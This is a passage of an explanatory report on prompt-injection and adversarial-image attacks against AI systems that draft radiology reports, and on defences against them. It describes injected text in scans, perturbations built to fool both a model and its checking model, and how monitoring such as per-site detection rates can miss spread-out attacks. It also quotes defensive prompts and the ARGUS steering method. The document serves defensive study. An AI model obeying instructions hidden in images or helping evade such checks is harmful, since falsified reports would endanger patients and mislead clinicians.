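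In the most common arrangement, a radiologist edits and signs a draft written by the model. According to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, the company's VLMs had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams by 22 October 2026, with an average of more than 37,000 a day. The models are still investigational, and radiologists use them under a research protocol. In Europe, a2z-Drafter drafts CT reports and holds a CE certificate as a Class IIb medical device, the second-highest risk class. Its maker, a2z Radiology AI (2026), states that the physician independently reviews the complete study. Neither arrangement is meant to be partial review, but a signature doesn't show whether the radiologist examined every slice or skimmed the draft.

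A hospital could instead have radiologists check a random sample of reports against the scans. Sampling is a familiar way to audit quality after the reports have gone out, but none of the products described here relies on it alone.

Software can also choose which reports a person checks. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, a 2025 experiment on 1,000 archived reports, cut the number that needed human review from 192 to 88. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), a language model flagged 90 of 638 reports, 80 of them for mismatches within or between sections. Both systems check only the text of a report, not the scan.

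The last option is to let software report normal exams without a radiologist. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* discusses ChestLink, an Oxipit product that does this for chest X-rays. In September 2026, Vara, a Berlin company, announced the first certificate for this kind of autonomous reporting in breast screening.

| Form of review | Example | Date | Regulatory status |
|---|---|---|---|
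| Radiologist edits and signs a draft | Mosaic's VLMs | In use in 2026 | US research protocol |
| Radiologist edits and signs a draft | a2z-Drafter | EU distribution deal, December 2026 | CE Class IIb, not cleared in the US |
| Person checks flagged reports | Multi-pass proofreader | 2025 | Experiment on old reports |
| Nobody reads exams classed as normal | ChestLink | March 2022 | CE Class IIb |
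| Nobody reads exams classed as normal | Vara's Autonomous Triage | September 2026 | CE Class IIb, rollout subject to national guidelines |

Despite its certificate, Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to start working this way immediately, and it says in its press release that any rollout depends on national guidelines. At least one radiologist still reads every exam that the system doesn't class as clearly normal.

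### What a reviewer can see

Someone who reads only the report cannot detect an omission, because "There is no nodule in the right upper lobe" could also appear in a correct report on a healthy patient. In a letter to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) warned that failures in radiology AI "may be silent" and show up as missed findings.

Checking the original image is much better, but the reviewer may still miss the attacker's text. It may be too faint or small to notice, or it may appear only in the resized image the model receives. Reviewers can also miss conspicuous things. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained an inserted image of a gorilla 48 times larger than an average nodule, and about 83% of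 the radiologists failed to notice it.

A radiologist who misses the injected text in the image can still correct the report, but she will probably blame the model for the error, so the hospital may keep accepting images from the same source.

### How often radiologists follow wrong AI output

A radiologist who has already read a draft may not judge the scan independently. Dratsch and colleagues tested this by showing 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories, which grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

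| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The result may not carry over directly to hospitals. In a real campaign, far fewer than 12 in 40 reports might be wrong, and radiologists could trust a tool that is almost always right more than they trusted this one. They may also take more care when a real patient depends on the answer.

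In a later experiment, Pesapane and colleagues used deliberately manipulated AI output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists who saw the output before forming their own opinion followed it in 65 of 180 manipulated cases (36.1%). When they read the images first, they still changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). Asking radiologists to look at the scan before the draft may therefore offer less protection than hoped.

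Adding explanations to the AI's output roughly halved both rates. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another experiment, in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations it was 63.9%, an improvement too small to be statistically significant. Explanations might also help less against an altered image, because in the surgical video test the false overlay changed the models' supporting details as well as their verdicts.

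Wrong reassurance may be harder to resist than a false alarm. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) covers an eye-tracking study of mammography by Taib and colleagues, in which only false AI suggestions changed how radiologists searched the image. The radiologists handled false alarms well, but according to the article, an AI result with no findings may be the riskiest case because it can suppress their normal search. An attacker who removes a tumour from a report produces that kind of result.

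These experiments mostly concern marks, categories or diagnoses. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested drafts directly in a pilot in which three radiologists edited simulated reports. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the drafts and planted one to three errors in half of them. Average reporting time fell 24%, from 573 seconds with a standard template to 435 with a draft. Three readers are too few to reliably estimate how often a planted error survives editing.

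*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* reports a larger reader study that used unmanipulated AI output. Radiologists changed their diagnosis in 25.6% of brain MRI cases after receiving AI support, and about four-fifths of those changes were correct. Junior radiologists changed their answers in 30.0% of cases and senior ones in 21.2%. Being willing to change a diagnosis helps when the model is usually right, but it also gives an attacker more influence over less experienced readers.

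Radiologists don't always defer to software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers given a first opinion by AI with those given one by a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from AI. But the AI also raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with it (80.8% versus 85.0%). The advantage in correcting wrong opinions may depend on readers expecting the AI to make mistakes.

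Researchers have therefore tested people on deliberately wrong AI output, including drafts with planted errors. None of these experiments produced the wrong output by injecting text into an image, and none measured how often radiologists catch an attacker's omission in an otherwise accurate report. A speaker in the congress session that Behrends covered called for radiologists to take part in simulated attacks, which would be one way to measure this.

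### Sampling 200 reports out of 1,000

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 reports and an attacker has altered 10 of them. Radiologists check a random 20% against the scans, and they catch half of the altered reports they see. Each altered report has a 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 chance of being caught, so on average the hospital catches one and sends out nine.

The chance of catching at least one is much higher:

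1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

This treats the ten reports as independent, which is close enough here. The result is sensitive to how many reports the hospital checks and how well the reviewers resist the draft:

| Reports checked | Share of altered reports caught when checked | Caught on average | Sent out on average | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 200 | 50% | 1 | 9 | 65% |
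| 200 | 20% | 0.4 | 9.6 | 34% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.25 | 9.75 | 22% |

The 20% in the third row is roughly how often the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were right after a wrong suggestion. If reviewers miss half of the altered reports they read, that half goes out even when the hospital checks every report.

Sampling is better at revealing a long campaign than at protecting the patients in it. If reviewers have a 10% chance of catching each altered report, an average of nine go out before they catch one. The attacker would have to alter 22 reports before the hospital had a 90% chance of catching at least one. If the attacker alters a single patient's report, the hospital has a 10% chance of catching it, and there are no later altered reports that could reveal the attack.

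Catching one wrong report also doesn't reveal the campaign by itself. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found sentences that needed correcting in 12.3% of AI-generated reports. At that rate, a sample of 200 would contain about 24 reports with ordinary errors, and reviewers who caught half of them would find about 12. The altered report would look like one more ordinary error unless someone noticed that several missed tumours came from the same imaging provider.

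### Reviewing only what looks wrong

Choosing which reports to review by their apparent problems makes sense when errors are accidental. The multi-pass proofreader reduced the reviewers' workload by more than half and, according to the paper's abstract, did not lose the ability to detect errors. But a report that omits the nodule from both the findings and the impression contains no mismatch for the software to flag.

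Suppose the proofreader sends 88 of 1,000 reports to a person and none of the ten altered ones is among them. The hospital then catches none, however good its reviewers are. A random sample of the same size would do better, because the attacker can't avoid it by writing a consistent report. The hospital could also divide a budget of 200 reviews between flagged reports and a random sample of the rest:

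| Reports reviewed | Altered reports caught on average | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 88 flagged | 0 | 0% |
| 88 at random | 0.44 | 36% |
| 88 flagged and 112 at random from the rest | 0.61 | 47% |
| 200 at random | 1 | 65% |

Every row is based on the assumption that a reviewer catches half of the altered reports she sees. The rows leave out the accidental errors that flagging would find, so they aren't a reason to stop flagging reports. They do show why a hospital that reviews flagged reports should also check some of the unflagged ones against the scan.

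Autonomous reporting creates a similar problem, because an attack that makes a diseased scan look normal also moves it into the group that no radiologist reads. ChestLink and Vara's system mainly decide whether an exam is normal and may not respond to written instructions, so a perturbation is the more plausible threat to them. However, none of the published material on these products reports such an attack.

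Vara relies on a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks each site's cancer detection rate, among other signals. If a signal moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. This is more likely to reveal an attack concentrated at one site than one spread across many. Suppose screening normally finds cancer in 6 of every 1,000 women. Vara's software runs on roughly 250,000 exams a month, which would yield 1,500 cancers, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 39. Ten missed cancers would not be noticeable against that variation. At one site with 5,000 exams, the expected number is 30 and the typical variation about 5, so ten missed cancers would stand out more.

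### The case for reading less

Hospitals don't have time for full review. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals check an average of more than 100 reports a day, and cites error rates as high as 15% to 20% under such pressure. Aidoc (2026), which sells radiology software, cites a finding that the time to interpret outpatient scans in the US more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. Screening programmes in Europe read every mammogram twice, although around 97% are normal.

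Radiologists' reports also contain errors. The chest X-ray study that found errors in 12.3% of AI-generated reports found them in 11.0% of radiologists' reports, and the margins of error overlapped. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a larger comparison in which reviewers identified missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. Mosaic says its models picked up findings missing from the original reports for all 50 conditions it tested, and that expert radiologists then confirmed them, but this was the company's own research.

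Trials of lighter review have also gone fairly well. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes a hospital study in which AI drafts made documentation 15.5% more efficient with no loss of accuracy. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. This halved the number of independent human readings without reducing cancer detection, though 38% more cases went to arbitration. A researcher quoted by RSNA estimated that AI could report more than half of normal chest X-rays on its own with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice, but said hospitals should first test the method on new patients.

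These results all concern accidental errors. An attacker can choose the patient and the finding, so a model with a low average error rate may still fail on the scan the attacker picks. But attacks may be extremely rare, and nobody has documented one on a hospital's scans. At 435 seconds per report, reading 1,000 reports takes about 121 hours. If an attacker altered one report in 100,000 and reviewers caught half of the altered reports, radiologists would spend about 24,000 hours for each one caught. At that rate, the main reason to read every scan would be to find ordinary mistakes. The calculation changes if a hospital receives a targeted threat or someone has a motive to alter a particular patient's scan.

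### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act generally treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device, as is the case for Class IIb devices. Article 14 will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

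The article doesn't require a radiologist to read every report. Vara describes its approach as keeping a human "on the loop", which means monitoring the system and returning to full reading when something looks wrong. In a press release, Vara presents ATMON as the continuous human oversight the Act will require. That is the company's interpretation, and such monitoring could still miss a few altered exams.

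These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into regulated products, which should include medical devices. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

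The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires evidence of a device's safety and performance for the manufacturer's intended use, followed by monitoring once the device is on the market. It has no general requirement that a doctor check each output. a2z-Drafter and Vara's system can therefore both hold Class IIb certificates, even though a2z-Drafter's maker requires a physician to review the whole study and Vara's system can report without one. For a hospital, the conditions attached to a particular product matter more than its risk class.

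In the US, report-drafting products have received the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but doesn't authorise sale. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reported two such designations for chest X-ray software in June. The FDA also still reviews related tools that detect or diagnose disease before sale. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the agency rejected a petition for a partial exemption in April 2026, citing the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after they go on sale.

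## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Radiologists can't recheck every scan, so hospitals would rather stop a manipulated image before it leads to a false report. They can check the image before the model receives it, make the model less likely to follow instructions written in images, compare the finished report with other evidence, or limit what the model's output can trigger. Several of these measures also interfere with text the hospital needs.

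### Checking where the image came from

A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel gives a different string. If the scanner calculates a hash when it makes the liver scan, the hospital can repeat the calculation before the model runs and compare the two hashes. Someone who can replace the scan can often replace the hash stored with it, so a plain hash isn't enough. The scanner can also sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check this digital signature.

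According to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, researchers proposed digitally signing medical images in 1995, and the DICOM standard for medical image files added signatures and trusted timestamps in 2001. The signature is stored in the file's header with a certificate identifying the signer, so any system that receives the image can check both. A signature can cover the whole file or only parts of it, so the hospital must make sure it covers the pixels.

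If the scanner signed the liver scan, anyone who added the faint line later would break the signature. Adding a false caption, a perturbation or dots placed for a resizer would also break it, because any change to the signed image does. But a signature can't reveal anything that was already there when the scanner signed the image, such as a false note in pen on a microscope slide. It also fails if the attacker has the signing key. On an invoice, a signature proves only which supplier sent it, and the supplier may be the attacker.

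Signatures also complicate ordinary work. Converting a scan to JPEG, cropping it or removing the patient's name changes the file and breaks the signature, so the hospital has to check the signature before any preprocessing. Legitimate scans would fail the check if an outside provider had converted them before sending them. Signatures expire, typically after a few years, which is a problem because hospitals often compare new scans with older ones.

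Checking signatures from other institutions requires a shared system for issuing and validating certificates. In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* named the lack of such a system as an obstacle, but a paper that old is weak evidence about hospitals today. Akbasli and colleagues' brain MRI experiment led them to recommend provenance controls, though they didn't test any.

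### Finding and covering text

Software can also look for text in the image and cover it. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) describes a selective version, TaCo-Guard, for wearable devices with cameras. TaCo-Guard uses an OCR program to find the text and a language model to score how suspicious each piece is. It covers only text that scores above a threshold, because covering all of it would also remove useful information. An instruction to call the liver healthy should score high. "Biopsy: benign" probably wouldn't, because it looks like an ordinary note.

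Software can't cover text that it doesn't find. *Vision Token Masking Alone Cannot Prevent PHI Leakage in Medical Document OCR* (2025), a study of patient privacy, notes that a detector that finds 95% of private details leaves the other 5% unmasked. Masking the visual tokens for private details reduced leakage by only 42.9%. For injected text, it's safer to cover the pixels before they reach the encoder, because each visual token also reflects what surrounds its patch. The paper lists tiny letters and altered font colours as ways to evade detection but didn't test them.

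Lu and colleagues had an image-editing model completely remove the instructions from each picture before a small open VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, received it. The attack's success rate fell from 25.1% to zero, and the VLM answered the users' questions almost as well as it did on clean images. The editing took about 13 seconds per image. When they repeated the test with InternVL3.5-8B, the attack again failed every time, but accuracy on clean images fell from 65.5% to 57.2%. Adding strong random noise instead also stopped the attack on that model, but lowered clean accuracy to 42.8%.

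Those tests put the injected text in black on a white block next to the picture, where it is about as easy to find as possible. An editing model that redraws part of a scan could also paint over a lesion, so a hospital would do better to cover text with plain black.

Even if software detects text in images perfectly, covering that text can remove information the report needs. On a chest X-ray, a small L or R marks the side of the body. If someone has stored the image the wrong way round and the software covers the marker, the model may put a nodule in the wrong lung. Ultrasound images often include measurements that the report has to repeat. Covering the text on a form or invoice removes nearly all of its content.

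For CT, a hospital could black out everything outside the body and supply the patient's details as typed text from its own records. That would remove the line in the liver case without having to read it. For ultrasound, the software could allow only certain kinds of text, such as numbers with units, but an attacker could still change "9 mm" to "3 mm".

False alarms are another drawback. Suppose a clinic uses the text detector that Paul and colleagues tested to screen 10,000 skin photographs, 10 of which are altered. At the rates they measured, it would catch about eight of the altered photographs and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. If staff dismissed warnings out of habit, most of the detector's benefit would be lost.

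Compressing images and comparing them at different sizes, as Zhao and colleagues' ScaleGuard detector does, also belong at this stage, but they stop only some signals.

### Telling the model that the image is data

The easiest defence to add is a written warning to the model. Chen and colleagues tested two on their document images. In one, they told the model to treat all writing in an image as data and never as a command. In the other, they told it to call a tool only if the user asked for one in the current message.

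They also tried three defences based on OCR. In each, GPT-5-mini copied out the document's text, and the target model received this copy along with the original image. "Filtered" means that GPT-5-mini left out anything it judged to be an injection. These are the success rates for the exact tool call:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
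| Warning that image text is data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning about tool calls | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Filtered copy of the text | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered copy, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered copy between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The filtered copy alone left many attacks working, probably because the image still contained the injected line. Adding a warning helped much more on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The unfiltered copy gave the most consistent protection, even though it repeated the attacker's words. This may be because developers train models to distrust typed text marked as untrusted, and this defence presented the injected line in that form.

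The warning about tool calls hardly changed GPT-5.5's behaviour, even though it included the attack's typical opening words as an example. A hospital can't assume a warning that works on one model will work on another, or on the next version of the same model.

All these figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because Chen and colleagues had optimised the images against undefended models. A real attacker could optimise them again with the warning in place. In the OpenClaw test described earlier, the assistant's instructions already forbade following commands in outside content, but images optimised against that setup still worked when paired with a typed message. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, they worked every time. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) also cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve recent defences against jailbreaks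 and prompt injection.

In the medical experiments, warnings were particularly weak against false labels, and making models better at obeying the user wouldn't solve that problem. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) says the model has to recover evidence from the page while letting the user decide what to do with it. A model that did this perfectly could still accept a false biopsy result as evidence.

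Most notes are true, so making a model distrust them can lower its accuracy. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defence for groups of medical AI agents that answer exam questions. When a typed note gave the correct answer, the defence lowered accuracy from 95% to 88% in one system and from 96% to 91% in another. The test used text rather than images, but a defence against false captions could make a VLM ignore a correct pathology note in the same way.

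### Training and steering the model

Developers can also change the model itself. Lu and colleagues compared typed warnings with training and with their own method, ARGUS, using 1,000 test images. The injected instruction told the model to print ten random characters, while the user asked an ordinary question about the picture. These are the results for Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Defence | Obeyed the injected instruction | Answered the user correctly, attacked images | Answered the user correctly, clean images |
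|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% |
| General warning about injection | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| Order to ignore instructions in the image | 31.5% | 24.5% | 49.4% |
| Training to prefer the user's instruction | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% |

Telling the model to ignore instructions in the image made the attack more successful. Lu and colleagues suspect that this draws the model's attention to the injected text. Training was much more effective but lowered accuracy on clean images by almost nine percentage points, perhaps because it weakened the model's ability to follow instructions in general.

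ARGUS builds on the steering experiment described earlier. When the model starts to answer, a small classifier in an early layer checks for signs of an injected instruction. If it finds none, the model continues unchanged, which is why ARGUS didn't affect accuracy on clean images. If it finds one, ARGUS shifts the activations in a middle layer towards following the user. A final classifier in a later layer checks the finished answer and replaces it with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker.

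Too large a shift would damage the answer, so after the first token ARGUS calculates the smallest shift that should be enough. A classifier with weights w and offset b gives the activations a the score

s = w · a + b

where a positive score means that the model is following the attacker. To bring the score down to a safe value of −τ, ARGUS subtracts αw from the activations, with

α = max(0, (s + τ) / ‖w‖²)

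Suppose s is 3, τ is 2 and ‖w‖² is 0.5. Then α is 10, and the new score is 3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2. If the score is already −4, α is zero and ARGUS changes nothing.

Several directions of shift separate the two behaviours, and Lu and colleagues searched for the mix that best preserved correct answers to the user. Without that search, accuracy on attacked images was 44.5% instead of 46.3%. The final check mattered more for security, since the attack succeeded 4.3% of the time without it and 0.1% with it. If the model refused in a hospital, staff would at least know that the scan still needs a report.

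These are the best results for any defence that leaves the image intact, but the test was easy in some respects. Every test image used the same form of instruction in plain black letters, though worded differently from the training examples. The test included no attacks adapted to ARGUS. Lu and colleagues argue that ARGUS is hard to bypass without the model's weights, but if a hospital runs an open model, the attacker may have the same weights. An attacker with those weights and the classifiers could look for an image that fools both the model and ARGUS. Customers of a commercial model can't install ARGUS because they have no access to the model's activations.

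ARGUS could also interfere with legitimate instructions in images, such as the directions on a photographed worksheet. It would probably do little about false captions, because its classifiers learned only to tell two sets of instructions apart.

### Checking the finished report

A hospital can compare the report with one from other software. In the oncology experiment, giving the same image to another copy of the same model didn't help three of the four models, because the copy receives the same injected instruction. A different model may not make the same mistake, especially if the attacker used a perturbation that transfers poorly to other models.

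In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) examined a check on agents that control a computer, in which an independent VLM compared the first model's answer with the screenshot and the original request. They computed a perturbation that made the first model return coordinates and reasoning consistent with what the second model expected. The second model could therefore approve a wrong answer without being attacked itself.

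An image classifier trained only to recognise tumours or nodules doesn't follow instructions, so an order to write "healthy" might have less effect on it. But many classifiers use encoders like CLIP, which respond to text in images, so written words can still change their answers. *Dyslexify* (2025) found that added text lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based melanoma classifier by up to 22%.

Dyslexify switches off the internal components that respond most strongly to written words. This raised accuracy under attack by up to 19.3%, and accuracy on clean images also rose in three of four datasets. A report generator that has to read labels couldn't use this method, because it would lose that ability, but a narrow tumour classifier could, because it doesn't need to read. The classifier would still miss findings outside its training, and a perturbation might mislead both it and the report generator.

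The hospital could also run the report generator twice, once on the original scan and once with all text covered. If the model reports a tumour only when the text is covered, the text has probably suppressed it. Unlike a warning about instructions, this could expose a false caption. It wouldn't expose a perturbation, and the hospital would pay for two runs. Covering a side marker or a measurement should also change the report, so some differences would be legitimate. If ordinary variation between runs changed a major finding in 4% of clean scans, radiologists would have to check 40 extra reports per thousand clean scans.

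Another option is to require the model to mark the image region that supports each finding. A reviewer could then check the spot where the model reports a nodule, and software could reject a finding whose region contains only text. This helps against invented findings but not omitted ones, because a tumour left out of the report has no region to mark. If the model calls the liver normal, it can mark the whole liver. The coordinates can also be wrong, as the perturbation on computer-use agents showed.

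Researchers have tested these checks to very different degrees:

| Check | Tested against injection? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model | Yes, on medical images | The same text can mislead both |
| A different VLM | Yes, on computer-use agents, including an adapted perturbation | The attacker can make the wrong answer look plausible |
| Narrow classifier | Yes for the classifier's own answers, not as a check on whole reports | Covers few findings and may respond to text |
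| Second run with text covered | No published test on reports | Misses perturbations and text that the software doesn't cover |
| Image region for each finding | Not on medical reports; an agent test produced false coordinates | Can't locate an omission |

### Limiting what the model can do

The strongest guarantees come from software around the model, but they cover only the system's actions, not whether its report is true. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two language models. The first writes a program from the user's request before any untrusted material arrives. The second reads the untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return values to the program. Ordinary software runs the program and checks each action against rules about where data may go.

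A reporting program might have three lines:

```
scan = get_scan(patient)
report = describe_findings(scan)
save_draft(report, patient)
```

If text in the scan tells the model to email the patient's records to someone, the program doesn't send them, because it has no step for sending email and the model that reads the scan can't add one. If the text tells the model to call the liver healthy, the model returns a false report, and the program saves it in the right patient's record, as designed.

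Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, make the same point with the example of an assistant that emails someone's schedule to their boss. An injection in the calendar can change the email's content, though it can't add another action. They also suggest restricting a model's output to a number or a yes-or-no answer. That would stop a report from carrying an injected instruction into the next program, such as one that writes patient summaries. But an injection could still make the model answer "no" when a scan shows a nodule.

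Foerster and colleagues call the two properties control-flow integrity and data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means untrusted material can't change which steps the program contains or the conditions for running them. Data-flow security means untrusted material can't manipulate the values used in those steps. CaMeL's separation of the two models guarantees only control-flow integrity. CaMeL's extra rules restrict where values go but don't check whether they are true.

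A false value can also make the program take the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a hospital's program might alert a radiologist if the model's output includes an urgent finding. An attacker who makes the model omit that finding prevents the alert without changing the program.

Dongol's formal proofs compare an agent that may obey injected text with an otherwise identical one that never does. The first agent passes the test if it can't leak anything that the second can't. One theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent passes if the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted material. Withdrawing the tools later leaves time for an injected call. The proofs cover only leaks, so an agent could pass and still falsely report that a liver is healthy, since that report may reveal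 nothing to the attacker.

Dongol also shows why approval should cover the exact content of an action. If a user approves only the sending of a message, an injected call can use that approval to send something else. In a hospital, a radiologist's signature should apply to the exact wording of one report, so that no other draft can be sent under it.

These designs can make general assistants less useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on a set of office tasks and says that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. Foerster and colleagues' version for computer-use agents retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for the simpler office tasks, because they had to cover many possible screens. A reporting system always follows the same few steps, so it would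 probably lose much less performance.

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, also note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output. They propose checking it for suspicious links, commands and contradictions with the intended task. That could catch a phishing message, but not a false finding such as "The liver is normal", which contains none of these. Their proposal to label data by its source may be more useful for reports. If a report were labelled as drafted by a model from an unverified outside scan, the software that writes discharge summaries could pass the label on.

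### One pipeline for the liver scan

Suppose a hospital combines these defences for CT scans from outside providers:

| Stage | What it stops | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Check the scanner's signature over the pixels | Any change after signing | Changes before signing, or by someone with the key |
| Black out everything outside the body, resize by averaging, and store the image the model receives | Text in the margin and dots placed for a resizer | Text over the body and many perturbations |
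| Find and cover text over the body | Most readable instructions and false captions | Text the detector misses |
| Run a model trained to resist image instructions, with a warning and no tools | Some of the remaining instructions | False evidence and perturbations |
| Compare the report with a narrow tumour classifier | Some omitted or invented tumours | Other findings, and errors the classifier shares |
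| Save the draft through a fixed program | Emails, other tool calls and changes to other patients' records | Any false sentence in the draft |

If the attacker adds the faint line after the scanner has signed the image, the signature check fails and the scan goes to a radiologist. If the provider doesn't sign its scans, the hospital can either send all of them to a radiologist or rely on the later stages, where blacking out the margin would remove the line before the model received it.

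The attacker could respond by writing over the body instead. Suppose they do this on 100 unsigned scans and the text detector finds the text in 83, the same share as in the skin experiment. If the model misses the tumour in all of the other 17 and the classifier catches 70% of those errors, about 5 false reports get through. If the text also misleads the classifier, so that it catches only 20%, about 14 get through. The number of false reports therefore depends heavily on whether the classifier fails on the same scans as the model.

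This protection takes up radiologists' time. If the text detector and the classifier each independently flag 5% of clean scans, together they flag about 98 of every 1,000. Checking those reports would take nearly 12 hours at 435 seconds each, the average time for editing a draft in the pilot described earlier. Radiologists would have spent some of that time correcting ordinary model errors anyway.

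A perturbation added before signing is harder to stop because it contains no text to cover, and averaging may leave enough of it intact to work. If the attacker has copies of both the report generator and the classifier, they can look for a pattern that makes both miss the tumour. The fixed program would then save the false report without an alert, even though the tumour would still be visible to any radiologist who opened the scan.
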